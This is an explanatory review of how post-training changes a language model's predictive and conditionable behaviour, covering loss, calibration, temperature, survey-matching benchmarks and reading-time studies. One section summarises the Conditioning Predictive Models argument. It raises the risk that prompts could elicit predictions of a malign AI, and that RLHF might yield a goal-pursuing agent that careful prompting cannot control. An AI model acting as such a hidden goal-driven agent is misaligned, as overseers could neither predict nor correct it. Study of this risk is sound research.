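# Measuring how conditionable a post-trained language model remains

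## What a predictor is, and what post-training changes

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Developers first train the network only to predict the next token in a very large body of writing, much of it from the internet. This produces a base model, which can continue almost any kind of human writing, so its output changes with the author, period or genre that the preceding text suggests. All later training is called post-training, and it turns the base model into an assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Researchers disagree about how much of the base model's adaptability survives post-training and how to measure it.

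### Prediction and conditioning

Next-token probabilities are enough to cover whole documents. The chain rule of probability breaks the probability of a text into the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it:

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

A language model produces a complete text by drawing one token from its distribution, appending it, and repeating. The context is everything before the next token. Conditioning a model means fixing the context and seeing what distribution follows from it.

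In an early demonstration, *CTRL* (Keskar, McCann and colleagues, 2019) trained a model of 1.63 billion parameters, small by present standards, on texts that each opened with a code for their source. The model was then given the same opening, "A knife", under different codes. Under the code for horror stories, the continuation had a scream, a spider and a narrator with a racing heart. Under the code for product reviews, it described a tool that did its job well and gave it a rating of 4.0. The opening "My neighbor is" led to a complaint about a jerk under one code and a threatened lawsuit over a swimming pool under another. For part of the training text, the code was the document's web address, and invented addresses could then set the topic or even the date of the continuation. Ordinary base models have no special codes, but a byline, a dateline or the layout of a forum page affects their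 continuations in a similar way.

A predictor, in the strict sense, is a model whose probabilities match how text or answers are really distributed, given the context. A model is conditionable if, when the context changes, its distribution shifts as the real one would. Asking an assistant for pirate talk is a much weaker test, because it shows whether the output changes but not whether the new distribution is right.

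### Loss, entropy and calibration

The standard score for prediction is the loss: the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to what people really wrote. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, and one can read it as the number of equally likely options that would leave the same uncertainty. Write p for the true distribution of human text and q for the model's. Adding and subtracting log p inside the average splits the expected loss in two:

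E[−log q(x)] = E[−log p(x)] + E[log (p(x) / q(x))] = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

Both averages run over human text. H(p) is the entropy of that text, the uncertainty that remains even if you know the true frequencies. KL(p‖q) is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from human text to the model, which is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) interprets the training loss of large models as the sum of these two terms. The entropy doesn't depend on the model, so a lower loss on the same text always means a smaller divergence.

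Suppose that half of the documents beginning "A knife" are reviews and half are horror stories, and that a product description follows in 90 percent of the reviews and 10 percent of the stories. A model that reproduces these frequencies has a loss of 0.325 (in natural logarithms) and a perplexity of 1.38. Its KL divergence from the true distribution is zero, so all of its loss is entropy. A model that ignores the genre and always gives the product description a probability of 50 percent has a loss of 0.693 and a perplexity of 2. The difference in loss, 0.368, is its KL divergence, the extra loss from ignoring the context.

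Nobody knows the entropy of real text. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) shows that it falls as the context grows longer, and uses the losses of well-trained models to estimate an upper bound, because there are far too many possible contexts to count. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) points out that nobody can tell how much of a model's loss on a single word is entropy and how much is error without asking people. Comparing a base model with its own post-trained version avoids this problem, because if both read the same text, the entropy cancels and the difference between their losses is exactly the difference between their divergences.

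Calibration is a separate property. A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that events it gives a 70 percent probability happen 70 percent of the time. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) explain why training to minimize the loss should produce calibration. If a model puts 70 percent on its top answer across some set of questions but is right on only 60 percent of them, slightly lowering that probability in those cases would reduce the loss. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no such adjustment would reduce the loss, and then assume, plausibly, that pretraining leaves few easy improvements.

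Nakkiran and colleagues tested the idea by drawing 50 answers to each question, grouping them by meaning, and comparing the largest group's share of the answers with how often that group was right. In more than 650 evaluations, base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, even the small ones, while many post-trained models were overconfident. Base models were also poorly calibrated on mathematics when they reasoned step by step before answering, so post-training is not the only cause of poor calibration.

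Those experiments measure calibration against the correct answer, so a model could be calibrated on trivia and still misjudge what share of the public believes a falsehood. A model can also be calibrated without being conditionable at all. The genre-blind model in the knife example is perfectly calibrated, because a product description does follow half the time.

### What each stage of post-training optimises

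Base models make awkward assistants. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, notes that a base model may continue a question about the capital of Italy with more questions, because quiz questions in its training text tend to come in series. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares how two large models continue the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base model, Llama 3.1 405B, named George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, an executive order, a gambling law and some facts about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped. Most users would prefer the post-trained model's answer, though the base model's output looks much more like a web page.

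Developers usually turn a predictor into an assistant in three stages. The first is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which they collect prompts with good responses and train the model to reproduce the responses, using the same next-token loss as before. The model now learns to predict the answers of an ideal assistant instead of human writing at large, and nothing in the objective preserves the old distribution.

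Preference tuning works on whole responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare responses, a second network (the reward model) learns to score responses as the raters would, and training then pushes the language model toward responses that score highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on pairs of responses, raising the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. Lambert stresses that preference tuning also supplies negative examples (responses to avoid), which imitation never does.

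The newest stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the outcome. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes a recipe that uses mathematics problems with known answers and instructions that a rule can check for compliance, with a binary reward for each attempt.

Both kinds of reinforcement learning maximise the expected reward of the model's own responses, E[r(x, y)], where x is the prompt and y is a response sampled from the model. On its own, this objective is highest when the model puts all its probability on the responses with the highest reward, regardless of how often people write them. If two responses earn the same reward, any split between them is equally good, including one that never produces the second. Developers commonly limit how far the model moves from its starting point by adding a penalty on the KL divergence from the starting model.

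The line between base and post-trained models is less sharp than the definitions suggest. *Information Capacity* (2025) notes that the pretraining text of some open base models already contains synthetic instruction data. One such series, Seed-OSS, also includes a base model trained without this data. A comparison "before and after" post-training may therefore start from a model that already behaves somewhat like an assistant.

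### Why keep a predictor

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) make the fullest argument from safety in *Conditioning Predictive Models*. They wanted a way to get expert and even slightly superhuman work out of a language model without first solving the problem of reading off what the model internally represents about the world. They picture a pretrained model as a predictor of a "camera", meaning the whole chain that leads from events in the world to web pages and then, through scraping and filtering, to the training text. A prompt then amounts to the observation that the camera recorded certain words. The model infers what sort of world would have produced those words and continues the text accordingly.

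The proposal is to choose observations whose most likely explanation is a capable human working on, for instance, AI safety research, in a world where no AI system could have written the text. Otherwise, a prompt that implies extraordinarily good work might lead the model to predict the output of an advanced AI, possibly a malign one.

Hubinger and colleagues ran their own trials on OpenAI models that had already been fine-tuned. Given a title promising a full solution to the AI alignment problem, text-davinci-003 wrote an essay on why no single solution exists. When the words "ARC Technical Report", which name a research organisation in the field, came before the title, the same model wrote the introduction to a report that claimed to present a full solution. A prompt can fix only the text that is observed, not the facts behind it. They acknowledge that nobody could tell whether the report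 was the model's best attempt at a solution.

Dates caused further problems. The related model text-davinci-002 often labelled newspaper articles inauthentic when they were dated after 2022, although it had judged the same articles authentic with earlier dates. It also accepted a report of snow in New York in July. One suggested remedy is to mark every training document with its true date and web address, so that users can later set these directly. Keskar and colleagues had used much the same method.

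All of this assumes that the model is a predictor. Hubinger and colleagues' "RLHF conditioning hypothesis" holds that RLHF produces a model that still predicts, but with some built-in condition such as "this text is helpful". The alternative is that RLHF produces an agent, which selects outputs for their effect on some goal. The two could behave alike in every test, but careful prompts can control only the predictor.

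They see two ways the hypothesis could fail. First, a base model must contain machinery for predicting people who plan and pursue goals, and once training no longer targets prediction in general, it might keep that machinery and discard the rest. Second, training might encode a simple goal more easily than a full description of the right helpful character. They call the hypothesis "plausible, but uncertain".

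They also note that the direction of the KL divergence differs. Pretraining minimises KL(p‖q), which is large when people write things the model gives little probability. If human approval is read as probability under the human distribution, RLHF is closer to minimising KL(q‖p), which is large when the model writes things people would not and is barely affected by what it leaves out. On this account, we should expect the loss of variety that users reported in 2022 as mode collapse. Jozdien (2022), in *[ASoT] Finetuning, RL, and GPT's world prior*, offered a milder reading of the same reports. Text full of politeness and equivocation is evidence for a world where people write that way, so the model still predicts, but for a shifted and narrower set of worlds. If that is right, the damage is a change in which population the model predicts, and a strong enough context might partly undo it.

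A more everyday reason comes from the social sciences, where researchers use language models as stand-ins for people in surveys and experiments. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) write that accurate stand-ins could simulate patients for training psychiatrists, predict the response to a policy before a government adopts it, and model how students learn. Such work requires a model to reproduce people's errors and the variation in their behaviour, as well as their most common behaviour. If 60 percent of a population favour a measure, a model that answers "favour" on every run would put support at 100 percent. Yet most of these studies use post-trained models, which are easier to obtain and to prompt. Sometimes researchers have no alternative. The latest generations of Qwen, a family of open models, have no base models in the larger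 sizes.

### Five measures and three disputes

Researchers have put forward five ways to measure what remains of the predictor:

- One can compare a model's loss on text that people wrote with the loss of its base model, as *Information Capacity* does.
- One can put survey questions to the model and measure how close its distribution of answers comes to that of a target population, a closeness that goes by the name of distributional alignment.
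- Binz and colleagues take records of psychological experiments and compute the probability that a model gives to each choice the participants really made.
- A test of context changes the author, date, genre or examples in the prompt and checks whether the output moves as the real distribution does.
- Output diversity is the difference among repeated samples for one prompt, which *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) follows from the base model through each later stage.

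Three disputes follow from them. The first is whether post-training destroys the ability to predict or only makes it harder to reach. *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) asked whether next-token prediction might still be hidden in the weights of RLHF models. Further training on the target text did not restore it to the base model's level, and the paper left the question open. The second is whether to use SFT or preference tuning. In theory, SFT should do better because it keeps the loss under which calibration should emerge, while preference tuning drops it. In one family of models that Nakkiran and colleagues examined, the SFT version was indeed better calibrated than the one that had also undergone DPO, but that is only one family and one measure. The third is whether the five measures agree, or whether a model can do well on one and fail another. For example, a model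 that ignores genre can have perfectly varied output and still put product descriptions into horror stories.

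## The case for measuring loss on human text

Pretraining lowers a model's loss on human text, so the most direct test of what remains after post-training is to measure that loss again on text the model has never seen and compare it with the base model's. Only the true probabilities minimise the expected loss, so treating a likely word as certain, or spreading probability over many words where people are consistent, raises it. The test needs no questionnaire or raters, and every token adds evidence.

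Loss tests conditioning too, even though nobody changes the context on purpose. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, describe human dialogue as a mixture over speakers whom the model cannot see. Write c for the conversation so far, u for the next utterance and z for the speaker's character, mood and goals. The true distribution is then

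p*(u | c) = ∫ p*(u | c, z) p*(z | c) dz

To predict u well, a model has to infer from c which speakers are likely and weight their possible replies accordingly. If post-training weakens that inference, the loss rises wherever the next words depend on the speaker, just as ignoring the genre raised it by 0.368 in the knife example.

Accuracy would miss much of what loss on human text measures. Suppose that after a certain phrase, people write "tea" 60 percent of the time and "coffee" 40 percent. A model that gives these words 60 and 40 percent has an average loss of 0.673, while one that gives them 98 and 2 percent has an average loss of 1.577. Both models rank "tea" first, so they are right equally often, but the second has a higher loss than a model that gives each word 50 percent, which would be 0.693. On text that it writes itself, the second model has an average loss of only 0.098, because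 it rarely writes "coffee".

### Running the comparison

The test text should be newer than the training data of both models. A base model may have memorised older text, and if post-training disturbs that memory, the loss will rise even if the model predicts new text as well as before. The text should also be written by humans. *Information Capacity*, which ranks models by how efficiently they compress text, tests them on computer code that GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B wrote. A low loss on that code shows that a model resembles other assistants. The paper's Chinese test set is a published pretraining corpus, which some of the models may already have been trained on.

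Loss per token depends on how much text a token covers. On a multilingual mixture of books, web pages, code and papers, *Information Capacity* found that the average token covered 32.35 bits of text for Gemma 3 and 34.94 bits for DeepSeek-V3.1, about 8 percent more. A model with longer tokens makes fewer but harder predictions, so perplexities from different model families aren't comparable. A base model and its post-trained version normally share a tokenizer, so their per-token losses can be compared directly. To compare models across families, researchers can divide the total loss by the length of the text in bytes.

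Loss in bits also measures how far a model can compress a text. Arithmetic coding can use the model's probabilities to store the text in almost exactly as many bits as the model's total loss on it. The base version of Qwen3 8B had a loss of 2.868 bits per token on the mixture, where each token covered an average of 33.80 bits of text, so it could compress the text to about 8.5 percent of its original size, not counting the size of the model. When the samples were twice as long, the loss fell to 2.815 bits per token because later tokens had more context. A comparison should therefore use passages of the same length for both models.

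The chat template, which marks where each turn begins and who is speaking, is harder to deal with. Bare text gives both models the same prompt, but the post-trained model has had little recent training on it. Wrapping the text in the template gives that model a familiar format, but then the prompts differ as well as the models. A careful study would report both results, since a gap that appears in both is unlikely to come from the format.

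Results should also be reported separately for each kind of text, because an average can hide differences between kinds, as well as rare failures. *BehaviorBox* (2025), a method for finding the kinds of text on which two models differ, measured perplexity more than 4 higher for Llama-7B-Chat than for its base model, and nearly 3 higher for a DPO version of OLMo 7B than for its base. But both post-trained models predicted conversational phrases and common constructions better than their base models did. OLMo's DPO version, for instance, was better at completing "have a word with". The Llama base model was better than the chat version at predicting source attributions and archival formatting. These help show what kind of document a text is, so a decline there could matter more for conditioning than its effect on the average suggests.

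### Llama 2 and OLMo before and after RLHF

In the founding study, *Predicting vs. Acting*, Li and colleagues compared Llama 2 with two post-trained descendants, Llama 2 Chat and Tulu 2, and OLMo with its RLHF version. They used nine corpora. Wikipedia, arXiv papers and the web collection C4 represented ordinary pretraining text. BBC stories and arXiv papers from after the models' release provided new text. The other four were a set of instructions with responses and three collections of conversations with chat assistants.

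The RLHF models had consistently higher perplexity than their base models. This is unsurprising for Wikipedia, but it was also true for the chat data, which resembles what the models had just trained on. RLHF evidently did something other than teach them the distribution of conversations.

Li and colleagues then looked at how widely the models spread their probability. When an RLHF model continued its own text, its top token had an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well below 0.7 for the base models. Li and colleagues also counted the tokens to which each model gave a probability above one in a hundred million. The RLHF models had far fewer such tokens than the base models on their own text, but slightly more on human text. Overconfidence like that of the 98/2 model may therefore explain only part of the RLHF models' higher loss on human text, since a model can spread its probability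 widely and still put too little on the right words.

The same result exposes a limit of the test. To compute the loss, a researcher gives the model the human text before each token, so the model never has to continue from its own words. In a simulation, the model does continue from its own words, and its output could be much narrower than a researcher would expect from its loss on human text.

To see this narrowing in whole responses, Li and colleagues drew 100 responses to each of 80 short prompts. They used nucleus sampling, which discards the least likely tokens at each step, and discarded more tokens for the base models so that the base and RLHF models produced a similar variety of short word sequences. Even so, the most common ten-token sequence appeared on average in 60 percent of an RLHF model's responses to a prompt. They then aligned the responses with software that biologists use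 for protein sequences, and found that the shared passages came in a regular order. They call a passage an "anchor span" if at least 30 characters of identical text appear at the same point in at least a fifth of the responses. When they asked for the differences between Python and JavaScript, nearly all the responses followed the same sequence of anchor spans, with more varied text in between. The base model's responses to a question about gene editing had no anchor spans.

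### What a change of temperature can repair

Plain overconfidence is easy to correct with a temperature above 1, which flattens the distribution. Setting a temperature T means dividing every log-probability by T, then rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one. In the example above, a temperature of 9.6 turns 98/2 back into 60/40 and removes all the excess loss.

Suppose the model also gives 98/2 in a second, equally common context, where people write "tea" 90 percent of the time. Its average loss over the two contexts is then 0.993. Changing the temperature changes the probabilities in both contexts equally, so they remain identical. The best shared probabilities are 75/25, which require a temperature of about 3.5 and give a loss of 0.562. A model that distinguished the contexts correctly would reach 0.499. The remaining 0.063 comes from ignoring the context, and no temperature can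 remove it. Temperature also can't reorder the options. If the model had put 98 percent on "coffee" in the first context, the best temperature could do there would be to flatten the probabilities to 50/50.

Researchers can use temperature to split the rise in loss after post-training. They choose the temperature that gives the lowest loss on one sample of human text, then score the model at that temperature on another. Any remaining gap to the base model cannot come from uniform overconfidence. It may still come from a bad prompt, and it doesn't show whether the weights contain information that the output probabilities no longer reflect.

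Base models seem to need no such correction. *Information Capacity* tested 14 of them at temperatures of 0.7, 1 and 1.3, and a temperature of 1 always gave the lowest loss, even for the Hunyuan models, whose developers recommend 0.7 for generating text. For post-trained models, a single temperature may not be enough. Nakkiran and colleagues found that post-trained models reasoning step by step were underconfident on grade-school mathematics and overconfident on a harder set of problems. Making the models less confident would therefore help on the harder set but hurt on the easier one, though the study measured confidence in final answers rather than single tokens.

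Li and colleagues tested models with the Shannon Game, using stories with the last word missing. The score is the number of wrong words that a model ranks above the right one, so temperature cannot affect it, because temperature doesn't change the order of the words. RLHF raised the average number of wrong guesses from 7.62 to 9.99 for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, and from 6.18 to 8.64 for the 70-billion-parameter one. The larger model's exact answers were right almost as often as before (66.5 percent of the time, against 67.6), so RLHF mostly worsened the ranking below the top word. In these models, at least, RLHF did more than exaggerate the base model's preferences.

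### Measurements since 2025

Comparisons on current models are scarce because they require the base model, which some developers don't release. *Information Capacity* notes that OpenAI never released the base model for its open model gpt-oss, and Microsoft never released the one for Phi-4. Where both versions were available, post-training raised the loss on plain text, more so in recent models than in older ones. The published scores for Seed-OSS, a 36-billion-parameter model, imply a rise from about 2.6 to 3.2 bits per token. The variant of its base model trained without synthetic instructions scored almost the same as the standard one, so including that data in pretraining did little to raise the loss by itself.

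The most recent figures come from Kang and colleagues, who measured models' perplexity on what a person actually wrote next in a conversation. They used Reddit threads, two collections of chats with AI assistants (including WildChat), and two sets of task-oriented dialogues between people (including MultiWOZ). The table gives some of their results, with the base model's perplexity before the post-trained model's. The last column shows the perplexity of each model's own replies.

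| Model | Reddit | WildChat | MultiWOZ | Own replies on Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.2 → 23.2 | 4.3 → 5.3 | 5.5 → 10.7 | 19.3 → 6.9 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 10.7 → 13.4 | 3.6 → 4.1 | 4.9 → 5.1 | 17.2 → 10.4 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 12.9 → 32.2 | 3.8 → 5.9 | 5.1 → 20.1 | 16.5 → 2.8 |
| Qwen3 14B | 13.3 → 86.0 | 3.8 → 6.4 | 5.0 → 72.2 | 21.2 → 3.3 |

The full results cover six pairs of models on five corpora. Post-training raised the perplexity of human text in all 30 comparisons, but the size of the increase varied widely. For Qwen3 14B, perplexity rose by a factor of 14 on MultiWOZ and 1.7 on WildChat. For Mistral Small, it hardly changed on MultiWOZ. Averaging over corpora would have hidden both results.

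Kang and colleagues argue that a faithful model should have about the same loss on human text as on its own, since both would come from the same distribution. The post-trained Qwen models fail this test badly. The base models pass only roughly, because their loss is higher on their own Reddit replies than on people's. A model can also pass while ignoring genre. The genre-blind model in the knife example passes perfectly, because its loss is 0.693 on both human text and its own.

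The difference in prompts is a more serious concern. Kang and colleagues had the base models continue a bare transcript, but instructed the post-trained models to play the user and write only the next utterance. Their figures therefore compare two ways of prompting as well as two kinds of model.

The opposite result in *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) shows how much this could matter. On users' messages from WildChat, their Llama 3 8B base model had a perplexity of 98.3 and the instruct version 26.2. Kang and colleagues, using the closely related Llama 3.1 8B on the same corpus, found 4.3 for the base model and 5.3 for the instruct version. Some of the difference arises because Naous and colleagues included opening messages, which are hard to predict with nothing before them, while Kang and colleagues scored only later turns. That can explain why Naous and colleagues'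 figures are higher, but not why their instruct model had a lower perplexity than the base model.

The format of the prompts is a more likely cause. Naous and colleagues tried several prompts for the assistants and kept the one with the lowest perplexity. Their results for the base models also look odd, because the 8-billion-parameter model did far worse than the 1-billion-parameter one, which scored 37.7. Larger models from the same family normally predict text better. When they trained models to imitate users, starting from the base version gave lower perplexity than starting from the instruct version, which would be surprising if the base model were the worse predictor of users. On balance, the evidence still favours the base models, but neither study shows how much of its gap comes from the prompts.

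### Evidence from reading times

Psychologists also use a model's probabilities on human text to study reading. People tend to spend longer on words that are hard to predict, so a word's surprisal (its negative log-probability) should help explain how long they take to read it. Kuribayashi, Oseki and Baldwin (2023), in *Psychometric Predictive Power of Large Language Models*, tested this with 26 models and two sets of English reading data, one from eye tracking and one from self-paced reading. They first predicted each word's reading time from its length and frequency and from the length, frequency and surprisal of the two words before it. Then they added the word's own surprisal and measured how much the fit improved.

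Post-training had a mixed effect on this fit. Adding surprisal from the Llama 2 7B base model improved the fit to the eye-tracking data by 10.33 on the paper's scale, compared with 8.97 for the chat version, but the chat version did better on the self-paced reading data. The instruct version of Falcon 7B did better than its base model on both datasets. But post-training raised perplexity on the eye-tracking texts for both models, from 76 to 153 for Llama 2 7B and from 98 to 132 for Falcon 7B.

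Reading times alone are a poor test of how well a model predicts text, because better predictors often fit them worse. The smallest GPT-2 model, with a perplexity of 209, fit the eye-tracking data far better than the Llama 2 70B base model, with a perplexity of 78. *Reverse-Engineering the Reader* (2024) likewise found that fit to reading times improved as perplexity got worse. A large model has seen far more text than any reader, so it may easily predict words that slow people down.

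Kuribayashi and colleagues fitted a line to this trend in the base models, and 32 of the 34 results for post-trained models fell below it. If post-training only made a model a weaker predictor, its higher perplexity should have improved its fit to readers. Post-training seems instead to change which words a model gives low probability, in a way that making a base model smaller does not. The 34 results come from only seven post-trained models, though, so they are weaker evidence than 34 independent results would be. Explicitly instructing the models to predict the next word did not change the outcome.

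### Does acting require predictability?

Li and colleagues think the loss of predictive ability may be unavoidable. An agent can plan only if its choices affect what happens next, and other things being equal, it does at least as well when it controls the next step as when the step is left to chance. When a model writes a long response, its own sampling introduces chance. If each token has a 1 percent chance of being incoherent, a 500-token response has a 99 percent chance of containing at least one incoherent token, and everything after it builds on the mistake. A model can avoid this by steering towards a few reliable anchor spans, but a predictor can't, because it has to preserve the real uncertainty of human writing. They conclude that a model of fixed capacity must trade prediction against planning.

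A weakness of the argument is that the two demands concern different texts. A model could be narrow when it writes its own response and broad when it reads a news story, provided that it can tell them apart. Li and colleagues' counts suggest this, since the RLHF models narrowed their options only on their own text. The argument therefore depends on models lacking the capacity to do both. If that were the obstacle, we would expect larger models to lose less, but in the Shannon Game, RLHF added 2.4 wrong guesses for the smaller Llama 2 model and 2.5 for one ten times its size. This compares only two models, but it doesn't support the capacity explanation.

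Sampling only a base model's most likely tokens also makes it more predictable, without changing its probabilities. But Li and colleagues found that even when the base model always chose its most likely token, it was less confident about its own text than the RLHF model was about its own. Restricted sampling also produced no anchor spans, so it evidently doesn't give the model a plan.

Kang and colleagues' figures partly support the argument. Among the four models in the table, post-trained Mistral Small predicts its own replies least well and has the smallest rise in perplexity on human text, while the two Qwen models predict theirs best and have the largest rises. But Mistral Small is an assistant too, and if it can do that job with so small a rise, acting as an assistant doesn't require a rise as large as Qwen3's.

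"Predictable to itself" can also mean two things. For Li and colleagues, it means that the model has little uncertainty about what it will write. Nakkiran and colleagues studied a second sense, whether a model can predict the odds of its own answers before it starts writing. They trained a small add-on to several Qwen2.5 base models to predict, from a mathematics question alone, how often the model would give each answer. The model's confidence tended to match its accuracy where the add-on succeeded, but calibration was poor where the add-on failed, as it tended to when the model reasoned step by step. A model that is predictable to itself in this second sense can predict that it will answer "tea" 60 percent of the time and "coffee" 40 percent, and plan for both without shifting to 98/2.

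## The case for comparing answers with opinion surveys

The lowest possible loss on human text is unknown, because researchers see only one continuation of each passage and can't tell how much of a model's loss comes from the entropy of the text itself. In an opinion survey, thousands of people answer the same question from the same list of options. Researchers can therefore see the true distribution of answers, apart from sampling error, and measure a model's distance from it directly.

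Supporters of this measure hold that a predictor should reproduce how a population's answers divide, as well as its most common answer. A model can improve at predicting the most common answer and still get the division wrong. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues, 2025) tested Modular Pluralism, an earlier system that combines several language models that each learned the views of a different community. Its top answer differed from people's on 55.6 percent of questions, compared with 72.7 percent for simple prompting. But its distributions were further from people's than if it had given every option the same probability.

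### From OpinionQA to distributional pluralism

In 2023, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues turned the idea into a standard test in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* Their dataset, OpinionQA, uses questions from the American Trends Panel, the Pew Research Center's representative survey panel of US adults. Most later studies use about 500 of these questions, chosen because groups of Americans disagree about them. The panel also records details such as each person's party, religion and income, so researchers can compare a model's answers with those of any of these groups. According to Suh and colleagues, this and other early work found that models' answers resembled those of wealthy and educated Americans in particular.

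In the same year, Durmus and colleagues built GlobalOpinionQA, which extended the test to other countries with questions from the World Values Survey and Pew's Global Attitudes surveys. In 2024, *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, by Sorensen and colleagues, named the goal "distributional pluralism", which means that a model gives each answer about as often as the target population does.

A base model could predict internet text perfectly and still do badly on OpinionQA unless the prompt made clear whose answers should follow. A survey question on a web page may come before a table of results, a blog post or a single reader's answer, and the people who write online aren't a representative sample of any country. Suh and colleagues add that pretraining text rarely links an opinion to a clear description of the group that holds it. A poor match with survey answers is easiest to interpret by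 comparing a base model with its post-trained version on the same test.

### Measuring the distance

Write P for the distribution of people's answers and Q for the model's. The total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences:

TVD(P, Q) = ½ Σₐ |P(a) − Q(a)|

The distance between two answer distributions is the share of answers that would have to change to turn one into the other. It ranges from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no overlap. If people split 70/30 on a question and the model splits 95/5, the distance is 0.25.

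The Jensen–Shannon divergence uses the KL divergence, but compares each distribution with their average, M = ½(P + Q):

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

In the same example, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.059 in natural logarithms, where the maximum is 0.693. The averaging keeps it finite, whereas KL(P‖Q) is infinite if the model gives no probability to an answer that even one person chose.

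Neither measure accounts for the order of the options. If most people answer "somewhat likely", a model that puts all its probability on "very unlikely" is no further from the survey than one that puts it all on "very likely". Suh and colleagues therefore use the Wasserstein distance, which also counts how far along the scale the model's answers would have to move to match the survey.

### SimBench

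The largest comparison so far is *SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025), which puts 20 datasets into a single multiple-choice format and tests 45 models on them. About half of the datasets are not opinion surveys; these include personality tests, general knowledge questions, moral dilemmas, choices between lotteries and ratings of jokes. The participants come from more than 130 countries, though all the questions are in English.

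The benchmark has two parts. The population split has 7,167 test cases, with at most 500 from each dataset, and the model has to predict the answers of everyone who took part, such as US workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing site. The group split has 6,343 cases from five large opinion surveys, and the model has to predict the answers of one group, such as people aged 30 to 49. For the group split, Hu and colleagues chose questions on which groups differ.

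The SimBench score compares the model's error with that of a uniform guess U, which gives every option the same probability:

S = 100 · (1 − TVD(P, Q) / TVD(P, U))

A perfect match scores 100 and a uniform guess scores 0. In the 70/30 example, the uniform guess is 50/50, at a distance of 0.20 from people's answers. The model's 95/5 split favors the majority answer but is at a distance of 0.25, so it scores 100 · (1 − 0.25/0.20) = −25, which is worse than the uniform guess.

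This formula fails when people split evenly, because it then divides by zero. For the published scores, Hu and colleagues divide by the distance between people's answers and the uniform guess, averaged over the whole dataset. That average is 0.335 across the population split. In a dataset with this average, the 95/5 answer would score +25 and the uniform guess +40. The model still does worse than the uniform guess on this question, so a positive score on a single question no longer means that the model did better than the guess. Only a positive average over a dataset means that.

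Even a perfect predictor could not reach 100 on some of the datasets. The lottery questions average only 17 answers each. If a population is evenly split, the result among 17 people will typically be about 10 points off, and a model that gives the correct 50/50 will seem wrong by that much.

The best score was 40.80, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a post-trained model from early 2025. The best base model, OLMo 2 32B, scored 15.90. Ten of the 45 models did worse than a uniform guess. The difference between the two best scores says little about post-training, though, because Claude's base model isn't public and OLMo's own post-trained version scored only 18.32. Pairs of models are more informative:

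| Model | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 8.84 | −12.04 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.75 | 6.36 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 11.92 | 20.75 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 13.34 | 27.61 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 2.56 | −21.36 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 13.83 | 9.59 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 15.90 | 18.32 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.12 | −0.15 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.21 | 16.56 |

Post-training lowered the scores of the small models and raised those of the large ones. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Hu and colleagues took the base models' answers from token probabilities but asked the post-trained models to state percentages. Stating the percentages of a population's answers is a separate task, and small models may be bad at it.

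The OLMo results also distinguish between stages of post-training. At all three sizes, the version with only SFT scored below the base model, with a low of −20.54 at 13B. Adding DPO raised the score to 9.42 at 13B and from 11.28 to 19.80 at 32B, but lowered it at 7B. At least for the two larger models, the theory in favour of SFT would predict the reverse.

More reasoning before the answer hardly helped. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored slightly lower with a reasoning budget (39.46), and GPT-4.1 fell from 34.55 to 33.11 when prompted to think step by step. OpenAI's o4-mini gained about one point with greater reasoning effort. Hu and colleagues suspect that step-by-step reasoning makes the simulated people too rational.

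Scores also varied between datasets. The best models did well on ordinary opinion questions, but often did worse than a uniform guess on a test of Machiavellianism, on belief in conspiracy theories and on jokes. Hu and colleagues suggest that post-training discourages models from expressing such views even on behalf of others. This explanation fits the jokes less well, and testing it would require comparing the five post-trained models' scores with those of their base models.

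### Consensus and disagreement

An average over all questions hides where base models do better than post-trained ones. Hu and colleagues compared 13 base models with their post-trained versions, sorting the questions by normalised entropy, which is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 1 when answers are spread evenly over the options. When nearly everyone agreed, post-training raised the score by up to 40 points. The gain shrank steadily as disagreement grew, reaching zero at an entropy of about 0.8, which on a two-option question means a split of roughly 76/24. Above that, the base models did better.

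Hu and colleagues explain this with the two directions of the KL divergence. RLHF narrows the model's distribution of answers, which helps when the population mostly agrees and hurts when it doesn't.

Part of the pattern would appear even if the base models had no information about public opinion. A uniform guess misses a 95/5 split by 0.45 and a 55/45 split by only 0.05, so any model that spreads its probability evenly will seem to improve as people disagree more. The Llama 3.1 70B base model had an average distance of 0.331 on the population split, hardly better than the uniform guess at 0.335. Its good results on divided questions may therefore show only that it spread its probability evenly. OLMo 2 32B, at 0.271, clearly had some information about public opinion. Comparing each base model with the uniform guess on the divided questions alone would show how much of the base models' advantage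 comes from predicting opinion.

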